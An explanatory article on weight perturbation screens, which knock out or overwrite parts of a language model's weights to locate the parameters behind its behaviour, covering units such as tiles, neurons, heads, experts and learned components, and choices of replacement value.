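# Weight perturbation screens: finding which parameters drive a language model's behaviour by knocking them out or overwriting them

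## What a weight perturbation screen is

A weight perturbation screen is a series of experiments on a trained language model. Each experiment alters one part of the model's weights, the numbers set during training, and records whether the model's behaviour changes. Together, the results show which weights a behaviour depends on. Interpretability researchers, who study how neural networks arrive at their outputs, use these results to decide which parts of a model to examine more closely.

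A modern language model has billions of weights, and training adjusts them all at once until the model predicts text well. No engineer assigns jobs to the weights, so there is no record of which ones the model needs for answering law questions or writing Python. To find out, researchers perturb parts of the model and see what changes. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle explain in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) that a part counts as important if perturbing it changes the behaviour of interest. Unlike a targeted experiment, which applies this test to a part that someone already suspects, a screen applies it to a long list of parts, so it can find weights that nobody had a reason to examine.

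### The recipe

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Mutagenesis screen to map the functions of parameters of Large Language Models*, ran a screen of this kind on Llama 2 and Zephyr, two open models of about seven billion weights each. Stripped of its particulars, the procedure is short:

1. Run the unaltered model on a fixed set of prompts and store the outputs as a baseline.
2. Pick a unit, meaning the part of the weights to alter in one test. A unit can be a single number or a whole layer. Hu and colleagues used tiles, square blocks of 64 by 64 neighbouring entries in a weight matrix.
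3. Alter the unit. Setting its weights to zero is a knockout. Replacing them with another value, such as the largest or smallest entry of the matrix, is an overwrite.
4. Run the altered model on the same prompts.
5. Compare the two sets of outputs by a readout, the measured quantity that decides whether behaviour changed. A perturbation whose effect on the readout passes a chosen threshold is a hit.
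6. Copy the original weights back and go on to the next unit.

The effect of one test is E(U, v) = R(θ with U set to v) − R(θ), where θ is the weights, U is the unit, v is the new value and R is a numerical readout. The test is a hit when the absolute value of E exceeds the threshold. If the output is text, E is instead a measure of the distance between the outputs with and without the change.

Steps 1 and 6 are easier to get wrong than they look. Without the restoration in step 6, the hundredth test would measure a hundred alterations at once. The baseline in step 1 is useful only if the unaltered model gives the same output twice, and a model that draws its words at random does not. Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, avoided this problem by always taking the most probable next word. Hu and colleagues let the model draw at random in most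 of their experiments but fixed the seed of the random number generator.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds its output to the vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix, and writes to it by adding the output of another matrix.

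A layer has two blocks, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). With x for the residual stream at one layer's entrance, the update runs

x′ = x + Attention(Norm(x))

x″ = x′ + MLP(Norm(x′))

where Norm rescales the vector to a standard size. Attention moves information from earlier tokens to the current one. The MLP works on each token separately.

Attention uses four matrices, Q, K, V and O. Q turns the current token's vector into a query, and K turns the vector of each token up to and including the current one into a key. The dot products of the query with the keys, scaled and normalised to add up to one, determine how much the current token draws from each position. V turns each token's vector into a value, the attention block averages the values in those proportions, and O maps the average back into the residual stream. Q and K therefore control which positions the information comes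 from, while V and O control what information is passed on. A layer runs several of these operations, called heads, in parallel, each on its own slice of the matrices.

The MLP in Llama-style models has three matrices. In the form that PyTorch's *FeedForward* documents, the output is

Down · (SiLU(Gate · x) × Up · x)

with the inner multiplication going entry by entry. SiLU is a smooth function that pushes strongly negative numbers towards zero and leaves large positive ones almost alone, so Gate controls how much of what Up computes gets through to Down. For a seven-billion-weight Llama model, the configuration that Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models, publishes gives the residual stream 4,096 coordinates, the inside of the MLP 11,008, and the model 32 layers. Q, K, V and O are then 4,096 by 4,096. Gate and Up have 11,008 rows and 4,096 columns, and Down has the reverse.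 Seven matrices in each of 32 layers make 224 in all.

The difference between rows and columns matters in what follows. PyTorch's *Linear*, the standard building block for such matrices, stores weights as outputs by inputs, so output i is the sum over j of W(i, j) times input j. Each row therefore produces one output, and each column reads one input. In Q, K, V, Gate and Up, each column reads one coordinate of the residual stream, while in O and Down, each row writes to one coordinate of it. Published work does not keep to this convention, so a column in one paper may be a row in another. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) writes every matrix the other way round, and Hu and colleagues flip only Up and Gate in their figures.

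After the last layer, a final matrix called the unembedding converts the residual stream into one score per token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores z into probabilities by dividing each token's exp(z) by the sum of exp(z) over all tokens. The model then picks a token, adds it to the text and runs again.

### A screen small enough to do by hand

An invented example, with arithmetic that comes from no source, shows the whole procedure on a model of four weights. Let

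W = [[0.2, −0.1], [0.05, 0.3]] and x = (1, 2).

The first output is 0.2 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0 and the second is 0.05 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 0.65, so y = (0, 0.65). The model answers "A" if the first output exceeds the second and "B" otherwise, so the unaltered model answers "B".

Take the top-right weight, −0.1. Zeroing it raises the first output to 0.2, still short of 0.65, and the answer stays the same. Overwriting it with the matrix maximum, 0.3, raises the first output to 0.8 and the answer flips to "A". Overwriting it with the minimum does nothing at all, because the weight already is the minimum. The full screen takes twelve tests:

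| Weight altered | Set to zero | Set to maximum (0.3) | Set to minimum (−0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left (0.2) | (−0.2, 0.65), B | (0.1, 0.65), B | (−0.3, 0.65), B |
| Top right (−0.1) | (0.2, 0.65), B | (0.8, 0.65), **A** | unchanged, B |
| Bottom left (0.05) | (0, 0.6), B | (0, 0.9), B | (0, 0.5), B |
| Bottom right (0.3) | (0, 0.05), B | unchanged, B | (0, −0.15), **A** |

Both hits lie in the right-hand column because that column receives the larger input, and changing a weight changes the output by the size of the change times the weight's input. With the prompt x = (1, 0), the right-hand column has no effect because its input is zero. The unaltered model now gives (0.2, 0.05) and answers "A", and the hits move to the left-hand column. One of them is a knockout, in which zeroing the top-left weight changes the output to (0, 0.05) and the answer to "B". The hits therefore depend on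 the prompts as well as the matrix.

What a screen detects also depends on its readout. On the first prompt, softmax gives "B" a probability of about 0.66, and zeroing the top-right weight lowers that to 0.61. A screen could detect this change if it recorded probabilities, but not if it recorded only the answer, which is still "B".

### Changing weights and changing activations

Much interpretability work alters activations, the numbers a model computes while it runs, and leaves the weights unchanged. In the toy model, a researcher could set the first output to 0.8 during one run. On x = (1, 2), this has the same result as overwriting the top-right weight with 0.3. On other inputs the two interventions differ, because overwriting the weight changes the first output by 0.4 times the second input. This adds 0.8 when the second input is 2, adds nothing when it is 0, and subtracts 0.4 when it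 is −1.

In a large model, too, changing a matrix W to W + ΔW changes its output for a token with input x by ΔW · x. This happens at every token of every prompt until the change is removed. An activation intervention affects only one run and can be limited to part of it. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) applied such an intervention to sets of attention heads whose removal had made models write like people with aphasia, the loss of language that follows some brain injuries. Restoring the heads' normal activations only while the model processed the prompt, and leaving them knocked out while it generated the answer, reversed the impairment from 53 of 54 such knockouts. The heads evidently affected the answer through the processing of the prompt, which a weight knockout left in place throughout could not have shown because it would have affected both phases.

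Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, added random noise to weights partly because the same procedure works on any transformer. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, give a deeper reason for intervening on weights. A component whose activations look decisive may only be passing on or amplifying a signal from upstream, while the weights that implement the ability are elsewhere. To test for this, the team takes a base model and a version of it trained further to follow instructions, and copies the weights of a single component from the trained version into the base. If an internal signal of instruction-following reappears, those weights probably carry part of what the training added. By this test, the likely sources were in shallow layers, while heads in the middle layers gathered and routed the signal.

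Knocking out weights does not by itself distinguish the component that produces a signal from one that relays it, because removing either stops the signal. This is true whether the knockout is in the weights or in the activations. Sun and colleagues can make the distinction because they transplant working weights, which requires a second model with the same architecture.

### Genetics, lesions and pruning

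The word "screen" comes from genetics. According to *The need for unbiased genetic screens to dissect aggression in Drosophila melanogaster*, genetic screens became possible only with the discovery that ionising radiation causes mutations, which let biologists make mutants in large numbers. George Beadle and Edward Tatum irradiated the mould *Neurospora* and looked for strains that grew on a rich medium but not on a minimal one. They then supplied one nutrient at a time to find what each strain could no longer make, and found that three strains lacked enzymes for making three particular compounds. *From candidate genes to omics* describes how Christiane Nüsslein-Volhard and Eric Wieschaus later applied a chemical mutagen across the whole fruit-fly genome and found 15 loci that disrupt the number or orientation of the embryo's segments. Neither pair had to guess beforehand which genes were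 important.

Weight perturbation screens also follow the example of neurology. Paul Broca in 1861 and Carl Wernicke in 1874 inferred the roles of brain regions from what patients with damage there could no longer do. By the early 1990s, psychologists were damaging small artificial neural networks for the same purpose. Roll and colleagues cite Geoffrey Hinton and Tim Shallice, who reproduced errors typical of deep dyslexia, a reading disorder, and David Plaut and Shallice, who found that graded damage could produce opposite deficits in a network with no separate modules for the two abilities. The hits in a screen therefore don't necessarily correspond to separate modules.

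Pruning, which deletes weights that a network can do without, began as a way to reduce the compute needed to run networks. Because zeroing weights one by one takes too much compute, engineers began learning a mask, a pattern of ones and zeros over the weights that deletes as many as possible while keeping performance high. Hanna and colleagues describe how researchers later used such masks to find the weights that serve a particular language or body of knowledge.

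Experiments on language models soon became large. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, knocked out attention heads more than 50,000 times across 34 transformers, though they intervened on the heads' activity and left the stored weights intact. Yang and colleagues made 200,000 noisy versions of one model that takes pictures and text, and had each version name 185 pictures, for 37 million attempts in all. Hu and colleagues borrow terms from genetics, calling any output that differs from the unaltered model's a "phenotype" and an alteration without a phenotype a "silent mutation".

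Geneticists distinguish loss-of-function mutations, which remove or weaken what a gene does, from gain-of-function mutations, which strengthen it or give it a new effect. The two can have opposite effects. In fruit flies, loss of function in the gene *Toll* produces embryos with back-like tissue all the way round, while gain of function produces embryos with belly-like tissue. Knocking out weights corresponds to a loss of function, and overwriting them with an extreme value is the closest equivalent to a gain of function.

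Biologists run both knockout and overproduction screens because the two find different genes. *Mechanisms of Cell Cycle Control*, a study of yeast, looked at 12 genes whose overproduction left an excess of cells without buds. Deleting the gene had the same effect for only one of the 12. According to *The Current Situation and Development Prospect of Whole-Genome Screening*, overproduction can also reveal genes that a knockout misses because related genes compensate for the missing one. But a cell with too much of one protein may do things that no normal cell does, and *Peripheral Nervous System Genes Expressed in Central Neurons Induce Growth* gives the example of an enzyme acting on the wrong targets. Similarly, overwriting weights with extreme values may make a language model do things it would never normally do.

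The analogy is inexact in several ways. Overproduction makes more of a gene's normal product, whereas an overwrite discards the old value. In the toy model, overwriting with the maximum turned a weight that counted against "A" into one that counted for it, which reversed the weight's effect rather than increasing it. Overwriting a whole tile also erases the learned pattern inside it, so the test combines a loss with a gain. Finally, a gene is a natural unit with its own product, while the edges of a 64 by 64 tile are set only by counting off rows and columns.

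A screen also differs in timing. It alters a finished model and tests it immediately, whereas a mutant fly develops from the egg with its mutation, and the patients in the study by Yang and colleagues had all had at least six months to adapt since their strokes. Unlike a geneticist or neurologist, the experimenter has an exact copy of the undamaged subject and can reverse the damage with a single command.

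How closely lesioned models resemble people with brain lesions depends on what one compares. Yang and colleagues compared which pictures were hard to name for their model and for 88 patients. Six of eight types of response matched moderately well, with rank correlations between 0.32 and 0.50. The other two, both errors involving the sounds of words, did not match. Yang and colleagues had predicted this, because their model has no stage for assembling sounds. Roll and colleagues zeroed parts of the seven matrices in five models of about a billion weights, and compared the mixture of symptoms with that of human patients. Every symptom they tested for appeared, but in proportions largely unlike those of the patients. They treat the symptoms as the result of a stress test, and do not infer from them what the damaged part does in an intact model.

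## Choosing the unit: single weights, tiles, neurons, heads, layers or learned components

Testing smaller units locates an effect more precisely, but a screen then takes more tests, and each test changes the output less. Removing a large unit usually has a visible effect, but doesn't show which of its many weights mattered. Units also differ in how well they match the model's computation. The transformer's equations define the boundaries of a neuron or an attention head, while a tile's boundaries depend only on how the matrix is laid out in the stored file.

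The sizes below follow from the matrix dimensions of Llama 2 7B.

| Unit | Weights | Role in the computation | What a hit can mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single weight | 1 | Carries one input to one output | This connection matters on these prompts |
| Tile, 64 by 64 | 4,096 | Connects 64 neighbouring inputs to 64 neighbouring outputs | At least one of 4,096 connections matters, perhaps only together with others |
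| MLP neuron | 12,288 | Computes one number and writes a multiple of one fixed vector | This step of the MLP matters |
| Attention head | about 2.1 million | Selects earlier tokens and copies information from them | The selection matters, or the information does |
| Layer | about 202 million | Runs one attention block and one MLP | Something among thousands of functions matters |
| Learned component | Spread over a whole matrix | Reads one direction and writes one direction | This direction matters, if the decomposition is sound |

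### Single weights

Testing weights one at a time avoids having to decide which ones belong together. A hit shows that the weight matters on the chosen prompts, but not what it is for.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tried to supply the missing description automatically. Their method finds the kind of text on which a weight matters:

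1. Set the weight to zero, run the original and the altered model on the same text, and compare their predictions at every token. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions agree and grows as they move apart.
2. Collect the positions that account for 90% of the total divergence, with eight tokens of context on either side.
3. Give these passages to a language model, which writes 100 candidate rules. Each rule is a short Python function that marks the tokens where the weight should matter. One such rule checks whether the token is "import" or "from".
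4. Score every rule by switching the weight on only where the rule holds, and then only where it does not.
5. Keep the best rule and score it again on text that the language model never saw.

The scores rest on cross-entropy, the average of −log p over the text, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. Let CE₀ be the cross-entropy of the intact model and ΔCE the increase when the weight is zero everywhere. For a rule f, let CE(f) be the cross-entropy with the weight active only where f holds, and CE(not f) the cross-entropy with the weight active only where f fails. Then

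recovery = 1 − (CE(f) − CE₀) / ΔCE

inverse = 1 − (CE(not f) − CE₀) / ΔCE

In an invented example, the intact model has a cross-entropy loss of 2.3400 and zeroing the weight raises it to 2.3410, so ΔCE is 0.0010. If restoring the weight where the rule holds lowers the loss to 2.3401, recovery is 0.9. If restoring it everywhere else lowers the loss only to 2.3409, the inverse is 0.1. The rule's overall score is the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse, which is 0.9 here. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim call a weight interpretable if its best rule scores at least 0.75.

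A rule must also hold at no more than half of all positions. Otherwise the rule "always" would get a perfect score without describing anything. A rule that holds at random positions, with probability p, recovers about a fraction p of the effect and scores about p. With the cap, chance alone therefore gives a score of at most about 0.5.

The experiment sampled weights from the MLPs of four small models. Two are weight-sparse, meaning training forced about 98 or 99% of their weights to exactly zero. One writes Python and the other writes simple stories. The third has the same architecture as the story model but without the forced zeros, and the fourth, Pythia-70m, is an ordinary dense model trained on general text. The experiment's percentages count only nonzero weights.

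| Model | Passes on the text used to write the rule | Passes on new text | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, Pythia-70m | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

A weight counts as robust only if its average score over ten further slices of text passes the threshold and is clearly above a baseline for uninterpretable weights. Nearly all the apparent successes in the dense models fail this stricter test. In Pythia, only 47% of the variation in scores between weights persisted when the text changed, compared with 85 to 90% in the sparse models, so most of the rules for Pythia's weights reflected the text sample as much as the weight itself.

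Although the figure for Pythia is only 0.4%, the other 99.6% of its weights may still have effects that can be described. Most individual weights in the dense models have tiny effects, and when ΔCE is close to zero, both scores divide by a number that is largely noise. In the sparse models, roughly a quarter of the weights with large effects (a ΔCE of at least 0.0001) were robust, but the Pythia sample contained no weights with effects that large. The rules are also limited because they can test only nearby tokens. For example, one weight in the Python model helps determine whether a string is still open. Its best rule scored −0.98 when rules could use only the current token, and 0.83 when they could use tokens up to eight positions back. Changing the rule-writing model moved the pass rates by as much as 30 percentage points, although the order of the four models stayed the same.

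Given this result, single weights are a poor unit for mapping functions in an ordinary language model. Most tests would have effects too small to measure, and few of the measurable effects would have a description that holds on new text. Single weights are still useful for finding rare extremes such as super weights, where perturbing one connection is enough to ruin the output.

### Tiles and the order of rows and columns

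Hu and colleagues used 64 by 64 tiles because testing 4,096 weights at once makes it feasible to cover all of a large model. But a tile is a sensible unit only to the extent that neighbouring weights belong together, and in an MLP they do not.

This follows from the MLP formula. Let g(k) and u(k) be row k of Gate and Up, and d(k) column k of Down. The output is then a sum over neurons:

Σ over k of d(k) · SiLU(g(k) · x) · (u(k) · x)

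Each term is one neuron, and a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. If we swap neurons 5 and 9,000 by exchanging their rows in Gate and Up and their columns in Down, the model will produce the same text. For a simpler MLP with two matrices, *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) writes the reordering as W₁′ = PW₁ and W₂′ = W₂Pᵀ, where P is a permutation matrix. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) covers the gated version that Llama uses, and points out that the numbering is therefore arbitrary in any method that reports neurons by index. Each layer can also be reordered independently, as *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* (2025) notes, so neuron 500 in one layer has no special relation to neuron 500 in the next.

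A tile in Gate, Up or Down therefore contains 64 neurons that happen to sit next to each other. If someone shuffled the neurons before the screen, the model would behave identically, but the map of hits would change. The number of hits could change too, because ten important neurons might fall into one block of 64 or into ten different blocks. Tile screens can also miss a behaviour that fails only when two particular neurons in the same layer are both damaged. If Llama 2's 11,008 neurons per layer are in random order, the chance that both fall into the same block is 63/11,007, or about 0.6%, so a tile screen would almost always miss the pair.

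Order matters more in the attention matrices, because the rows of one head have to stay together. Whole heads can be reordered, as neurons can. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) shows that this only reorders a sum. Llama 2 7B has 32 heads per layer, so each head has 4,096 / 32 = 128 rows of Q. A tile with 64 rows covers half of them, so covering one head's part of Q takes two tiles vertically and 64 horizontally, or 128 in all.

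A row's position inside the head also matters in Q and K, because Llama encodes word order by rotating queries and keys. The method, rotary position embedding (RoPE), treats a head's 128 numbers as 64 pairs and rotates each pair at its own frequency as the token's position increases. Hugging Face's implementation, which Hu and colleagues used, pairs number n with number n + 64. Each half-head tile in Q therefore contains one member of every pair, so perturbing a tile affects all 64 frequencies.

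A tile that covers all the frequencies cannot separate a cluster of sensitive weights at a few frequencies from the rest of its half-head. *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity* (2025) looked for weights that affect theory of mind, the ability to reason about what other people believe. In layer 2 of Llama 3 8B, the sensitive weights in Q clustered around frequency positions 39 and 40. This pattern was absent in Jamba, a model without RoPE.

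V and O have no rotation to fix the order of dimensions within a head. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity* explains that multiplying a head's V by any invertible matrix changes nothing if its O is multiplied by the inverse. Half a head in V is therefore as arbitrary a unit as 64 neighbouring neurons, although the whole head is well defined.

All the layers share the residual stream, so its coordinates have to mean the same thing throughout the model. Rotating the stream can leave the output unchanged, but *ARO* (2026) shows that this requires the same rotation in the embeddings, every layer and the final unembedding. Coordinate 1,415 in layer 3 is therefore the same coordinate as 1,415 in layer 20, although coordinates 1,415 and 1,416 need not be related.

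| Matrix | 64 neighbouring rows | 64 neighbouring columns |
|---|---|---|
| Q, K | Half a head, with one member of each rotation pair | Residual coordinates |
| V | Half a head, in an arbitrary basis | Residual coordinates |
| O | Residual coordinates | Half a head, in an arbitrary basis |
| Gate, Up | Neurons in arbitrary order | Residual coordinates |
| Down | Residual coordinates | Neurons in arbitrary order |

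When the same residual coordinates produce hits in several layers, the repetition is evidence of something real. In the V matrices, Hu and colleagues found sensitive tiles recurring in tile columns 22 and 39 across layers of Llama 2, and in tile column 32 across layers of Zephyr. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies massive activations, which are entries of the residual stream thousands of times larger than the typical one. They occur at coordinates 1,415 and 2,533 in Llama 2 7B, and at 2,070 in Mistral 7B, Zephyr's base model. Dividing these coordinates by 64, the width of a tile, and dropping the remainder gives 22, 39 and 32, the same tile columns that Hu and colleagues found. Neither paper makes this calculation. The match strongly suggests that massive activations cause the hits, but it does not prove it, because each tile column also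 contains 63 other coordinates.

A single residual coordinate can also be the unit. The normalisation step before each block multiplies every coordinate by its own trained weight, so changing one of these weights rescales one coordinate for all the matrices that read it. *Unveiling A Core Linguistic Region in Large Language Models* (2023) quadrupled the weight at coordinate 2,100 in the 13-billion-weight Llama 2, and the model lost its ability to produce language. Changes at coordinates 2,800 and 4,200 had no noticeable effect. Coordinate 2,100 is one of the two where Sun and colleagues found massive activations in that model.

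### Neurons and heads

Neurons avoid the problem of arbitrary neighbours, because reordering them changes their indices but keeps each neuron's weights together. Each neuron in Llama 2 7B has a row of Gate, a row of Up and a column of Down, with 4,096 weights in each. Zeroing any one of the three makes the neuron's term in the sum above zero, since SiLU(0) is 0, so a knockout screen needs to test only one of them. Overwriting them with nonzero values has different effects, because the three vectors play different roles in the computation.

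The damage from a knockout depends far more on which neurons or rows it removes than on how many weights they contain. *House of Cards* (2024) zeroed the weights tied to the top five hidden dimensions in one early layer of Llama 3 8B, about 0.0005% of the model. This hurt performance much more than keeping those weights and zeroing several thousand times as many others in the same matrices.

A neuron can still combine several functions. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim examined a neuron in the sparse Python model that responds to numbers. The rules for its nine nonzero input weights separate single-digit, two-digit and three-digit tokens, among others. Judging by its activations, a neuron in the sparse story model appears to detect verbs such as "said" and "whispered". Among its 20 most influential input weights, six respond to verbs of speech, three lower its activation on verbs such as "thought"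 and "believed", and seven respond to commas and full stops. Not all of these rules passed the threshold, but they suggest that a hit on a neuron is hard to label because the knockout removes all of these contributions together.

An attention head is the natural unit for studying how information moves between tokens. Its weights are 128 rows each of Q, K and V and 128 columns of O, although in some newer models several heads share the same K and V. The effect of a knockout depends on which matrix is zeroed. Zeroing the head's rows in V or its columns in O removes its output. Zeroing its rows in Q makes every attention score zero, so the softmax gives all the available tokens equal weight. The head then still writes to the residual stream, but it averages over those tokens instead of selecting among them.

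Smaller parts of attention can also matter a great deal. *Unveiling Linguistic Regions in Large Language Models* (2024) ranked dimensions in the attention matrices of the seven-billion-weight Llama 2 and zeroed the top ones. In that paper's layout, each dimension is a row of O and the matching columns of Q, K and V. Perplexity, the exponential of cross-entropy, was 9.7 after zeroing one top-ranked dimension and 875 after zeroing ten, compared with 6.5 after zeroing ten random dimensions.

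Some functions are spread across several heads. Screening heads one at a time can miss such a function if the remaining heads still perform it well enough.

### Experts and whole layers

Many current models are mixtures of experts, in which each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, instead of one large MLP. A router scores the experts for every token, runs the few with the highest scores and adds their outputs, weighted by the scores. Experts are convenient units because the model already switches them on and off. Removing one means skipping it whenever the router selects it.

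An expert that registers as a hit may support almost everything a model does, rather than a specialism such as French or arithmetic. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2025) found a few such experts. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 6,144 experts, and removing three of them, one each in layers 1, 2 and 3, cut average accuracy on nine benchmarks from 70.2% to 55.0%. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy fell from 89.6% to 42.4%. Removing three random experts left the average at 70.4%, and removing three random experts from the same layers left it at 70.2%. The second control rules out the explanation that removing any three experts from these early layers would cause the drop.

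The damage was greater when the model reasoned at length before answering. Its score on MATH-500, a set of harder problems, dropped from 88% to 1.4%, and the model repeated itself until it reached the output limit. In DeepSeek-R1, removing ten of 15,677 experts reduced the average score on five reasoning and coding benchmarks from 75.6% to 1.8%. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose only from 3.33 to 5.18, so a screen that measured only perplexity would have badly understated the damage.

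Su and colleagues traced the effect to massive activations, which are extreme values that the super experts produce in the output of their Down matrices, mostly on the first token. These values enter the residual stream and cause later heads to direct much of their attention to that token, which is called an attention sink. Removing all three super experts from Qwen3 eliminated the massive activations and reduced attention to the sink by about 90%. An expert that a screen identifies may therefore support attention in general, regardless of the prompt's subject.

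Su and colleagues chose which experts to remove by the size of their Down outputs in the layers where massive activations form, rather than testing every expert. The same experts stood out on web text, mathematics, code and Chinese exam questions, and in the models before and after their final training. Removing these experts showed that they are critical, but this method would miss experts that matter for other reasons.

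Knocking out whole matrices or layers takes the fewest tests but gives the least specific results. Each block adds its output to the residual stream, so zeroing O and Down in one layer lets the stream pass through that layer unchanged. A hit shows that the model depends on something in the layer's 202 million weights. This can narrow a search, but finding the part responsible requires testing smaller units.

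### Learned components

The units so far come from how engineers built or stored the model. Parameter decomposition instead learns units from the trained weights. Goodfire, an interpretability company, developed a version called adversarial parameter decomposition, which Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) describe in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*.

The method rewrites each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices:

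W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

where Δ is a small remainder. Applied to an input x, one component gives u(v · x). It measures how much of the direction v the input contains, and writes that amount of the direction u. A component can involve every row and column of the matrix, so it can collect a function that is spread over many neurons or several heads. Reordering the neurons merely reorders the entries of u or v, which frees the unit from the arbitrary boundaries of a tile.

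A matrix can be written as such a sum in endless ways, most of them meaningless, so training favours components that the model needs on few inputs. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* gives the examples of the facts that Paris is the capital of France and that the sky is blue. Removing the weights that encode these facts should not affect the answer to a prompt that needs neither. A second network learns to predict which components the model needs for every token. Training then removes the others, fully or partly and in many combinations, and penalises any change in the output.

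The combinations matter because two components can cancel each other out. Suppose one adds 5 to a score and the other subtracts 5. Removing either one would shift the score by 5, but removing both has no effect, so always removing them together would make both look unnecessary. Random combinations reveal some of these cases. The adversarial version also uses gradients to search for the most damaging combination of removals, and trains the decomposition to withstand it.

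Braun and colleagues decomposed a four-layer model with 67 million weights. They allowed up to 38,912 components across its 24 matrices. About 10,000 came into use, and an average token needed 205. Doubling or quadrupling the limit did not increase the number in use, which suggests that the count reflects the model more than the settings. Most components in the attention matrices spanned several heads. For example, one component of the query matrix directs attention to recent tokens, and removing it weakened that attention throughout the layer.

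A component can also be knocked out by removing it from the weights. Given the text "< u , v", the model predicted a closing ">" with probability 0.547. Knocking out one component in layer 3 lowered this to 0.158, knocking out another in layer 2 lowered it to 0.243, and knocking out both lowered it to 0.046. The model's predictions shifted to other closing marks, so it apparently still represented that a bracket was open, but not which kind.

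Components can also be overwritten. Braun and colleagues found one that is active on the first character of an emoticon and replaced its output direction with the direction for the letter "o", which made the model turn emoticons into surprised faces. For comparison, they trained LoRA adapters, which are small low-rank additions to the same matrix. An adapter trained on 947 examples made the change with fewer side effects than the manual edit. One trained on ten examples had fewer side effects than the manual edit on nearby text but more elsewhere. They chose the emoticon task because its components were unusually clear, so the result shows what is possible in a favourable case.

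The decomposition is also less robust than it was trained to be. An adversary that chooses among supposedly unnecessary components can push the output to a KL divergence of 0.83 from the original with 20 optimisation steps, and to 40.2 with 320 steps, where the predictions no longer resemble the original ones. The intact model has a cross-entropy of 2.71. Running it with only the components marked as needed raises this to about 2.9 to 3.0, a level the original model had reached after roughly a tenth of its training compute.

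An example from the same study shows that a small set of components can produce a prediction without fully explaining it. After "The princess lost", the intact model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. With only six components switched on, the probability rose to 0.895. But when an adversary chose how far to switch the others back on, it fell below 0.0005. A set of 150 components kept it at 0.443 under the same kind of attack. Besides the six, the model relies on many other components to suppress competing predictions.

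Learned components correspond more closely to functions than raw weights or tiles do, but they require an extra decomposition step, and a hit on a component is only as trustworthy as that decomposition. Llama 2 7B is about a hundred times larger than the model that Braun and colleagues decomposed.

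## Choosing the new value: zero, average, noise or an extreme

Any new value affects a model in two ways, which Li and Janson (2024) call deletion and spoofing in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. Deletion removes information about the prompt that the old weights computed and later layers use. Spoofing sends false information to those layers instead, so the model either responds as it would to a different prompt or enters a state that never occurred in training. Researchers usually want to measure the effect of deletion, but a readout reflects both.

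A knockout can also cause spoofing, because it sets values to zero and, as Hanna and colleagues point out, activations and weights are seldom zero in a working model. If performance drops after a knockout, we cannot tell from the drop alone whether the unit was important or the zero itself did the damage.

### Zero and the mean in massive activations

Sun and colleagues give the clearest demonstration, in an experiment on massive activations. Llama 2 7B has up to four of these, two on the first token and two on the first full stop or line break. The largest is around 2,600, while the median activation size is about 0.2. The team replaced the massive values once, at the layer where they first appear, and let the rest of the model run normally. They set the values to zero in one version and to their averages over 100 text sequences in the other.

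| Model and replacement | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | Mean accuracy on five tests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, intact | 5.47 | 68.95% |
| Massive activations set to zero | infinite | 36.75% |
| Massive activations set to their mean | 5.47 | 68.94% |
| Llama 2 13B, intact | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Massive activations set to zero | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Massive activations set to their mean | 4.88 | 71.92% |

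Random guessing would score about 40% on these tests, since three offer two options and the other two usually offer four. The zeroed models therefore did no better than chance. Zeroing the same number of median-sized activations did not lower the score.

Replacing these four numbers with their means removes any information they carry about a particular prompt, and it changes almost nothing. The damage from zeroing them is therefore not evidence that they carry vital information about the text. The values have to be large, but they don't have to vary, and they hardly do. Across sequences, the largest has a mean of 2,557 and a standard deviation of 141. Sun and colleagues conclude that massive activations work as biases, which are constants added regardless of the input.

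Zeroing a value tests whether the model can work without it, while replacing it with its mean tests whether the model uses its variation, so neither replacement is simply the correct one. A researcher who had used only the mean would have missed that the model collapses without these activations.

### How much damage comes from the replacement

Li and Janson measured how much of the damage usually caused by ablation comes from spoofing. Their method, optimal ablation, replaces a component's output with the constant that does the least harm on a chosen task. To find that constant, they start from the component's average output and adjust it by gradient descent to bring the altered model's predictions as close as possible to the intact model's.

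The damage that remains with the best constant is a lower bound on the damage from any replacement that ignores the prompt. Zero and the mean are themselves constants, so they cannot do less damage than the best one. Resampling inserts the component's output from a randomly chosen other prompt. Its damage is therefore an average over many constants, which also cannot be lower than the damage from the best one. Any damage above the bound must be spoofing, because the best constant carries no more information about the prompt than the other replacements do.

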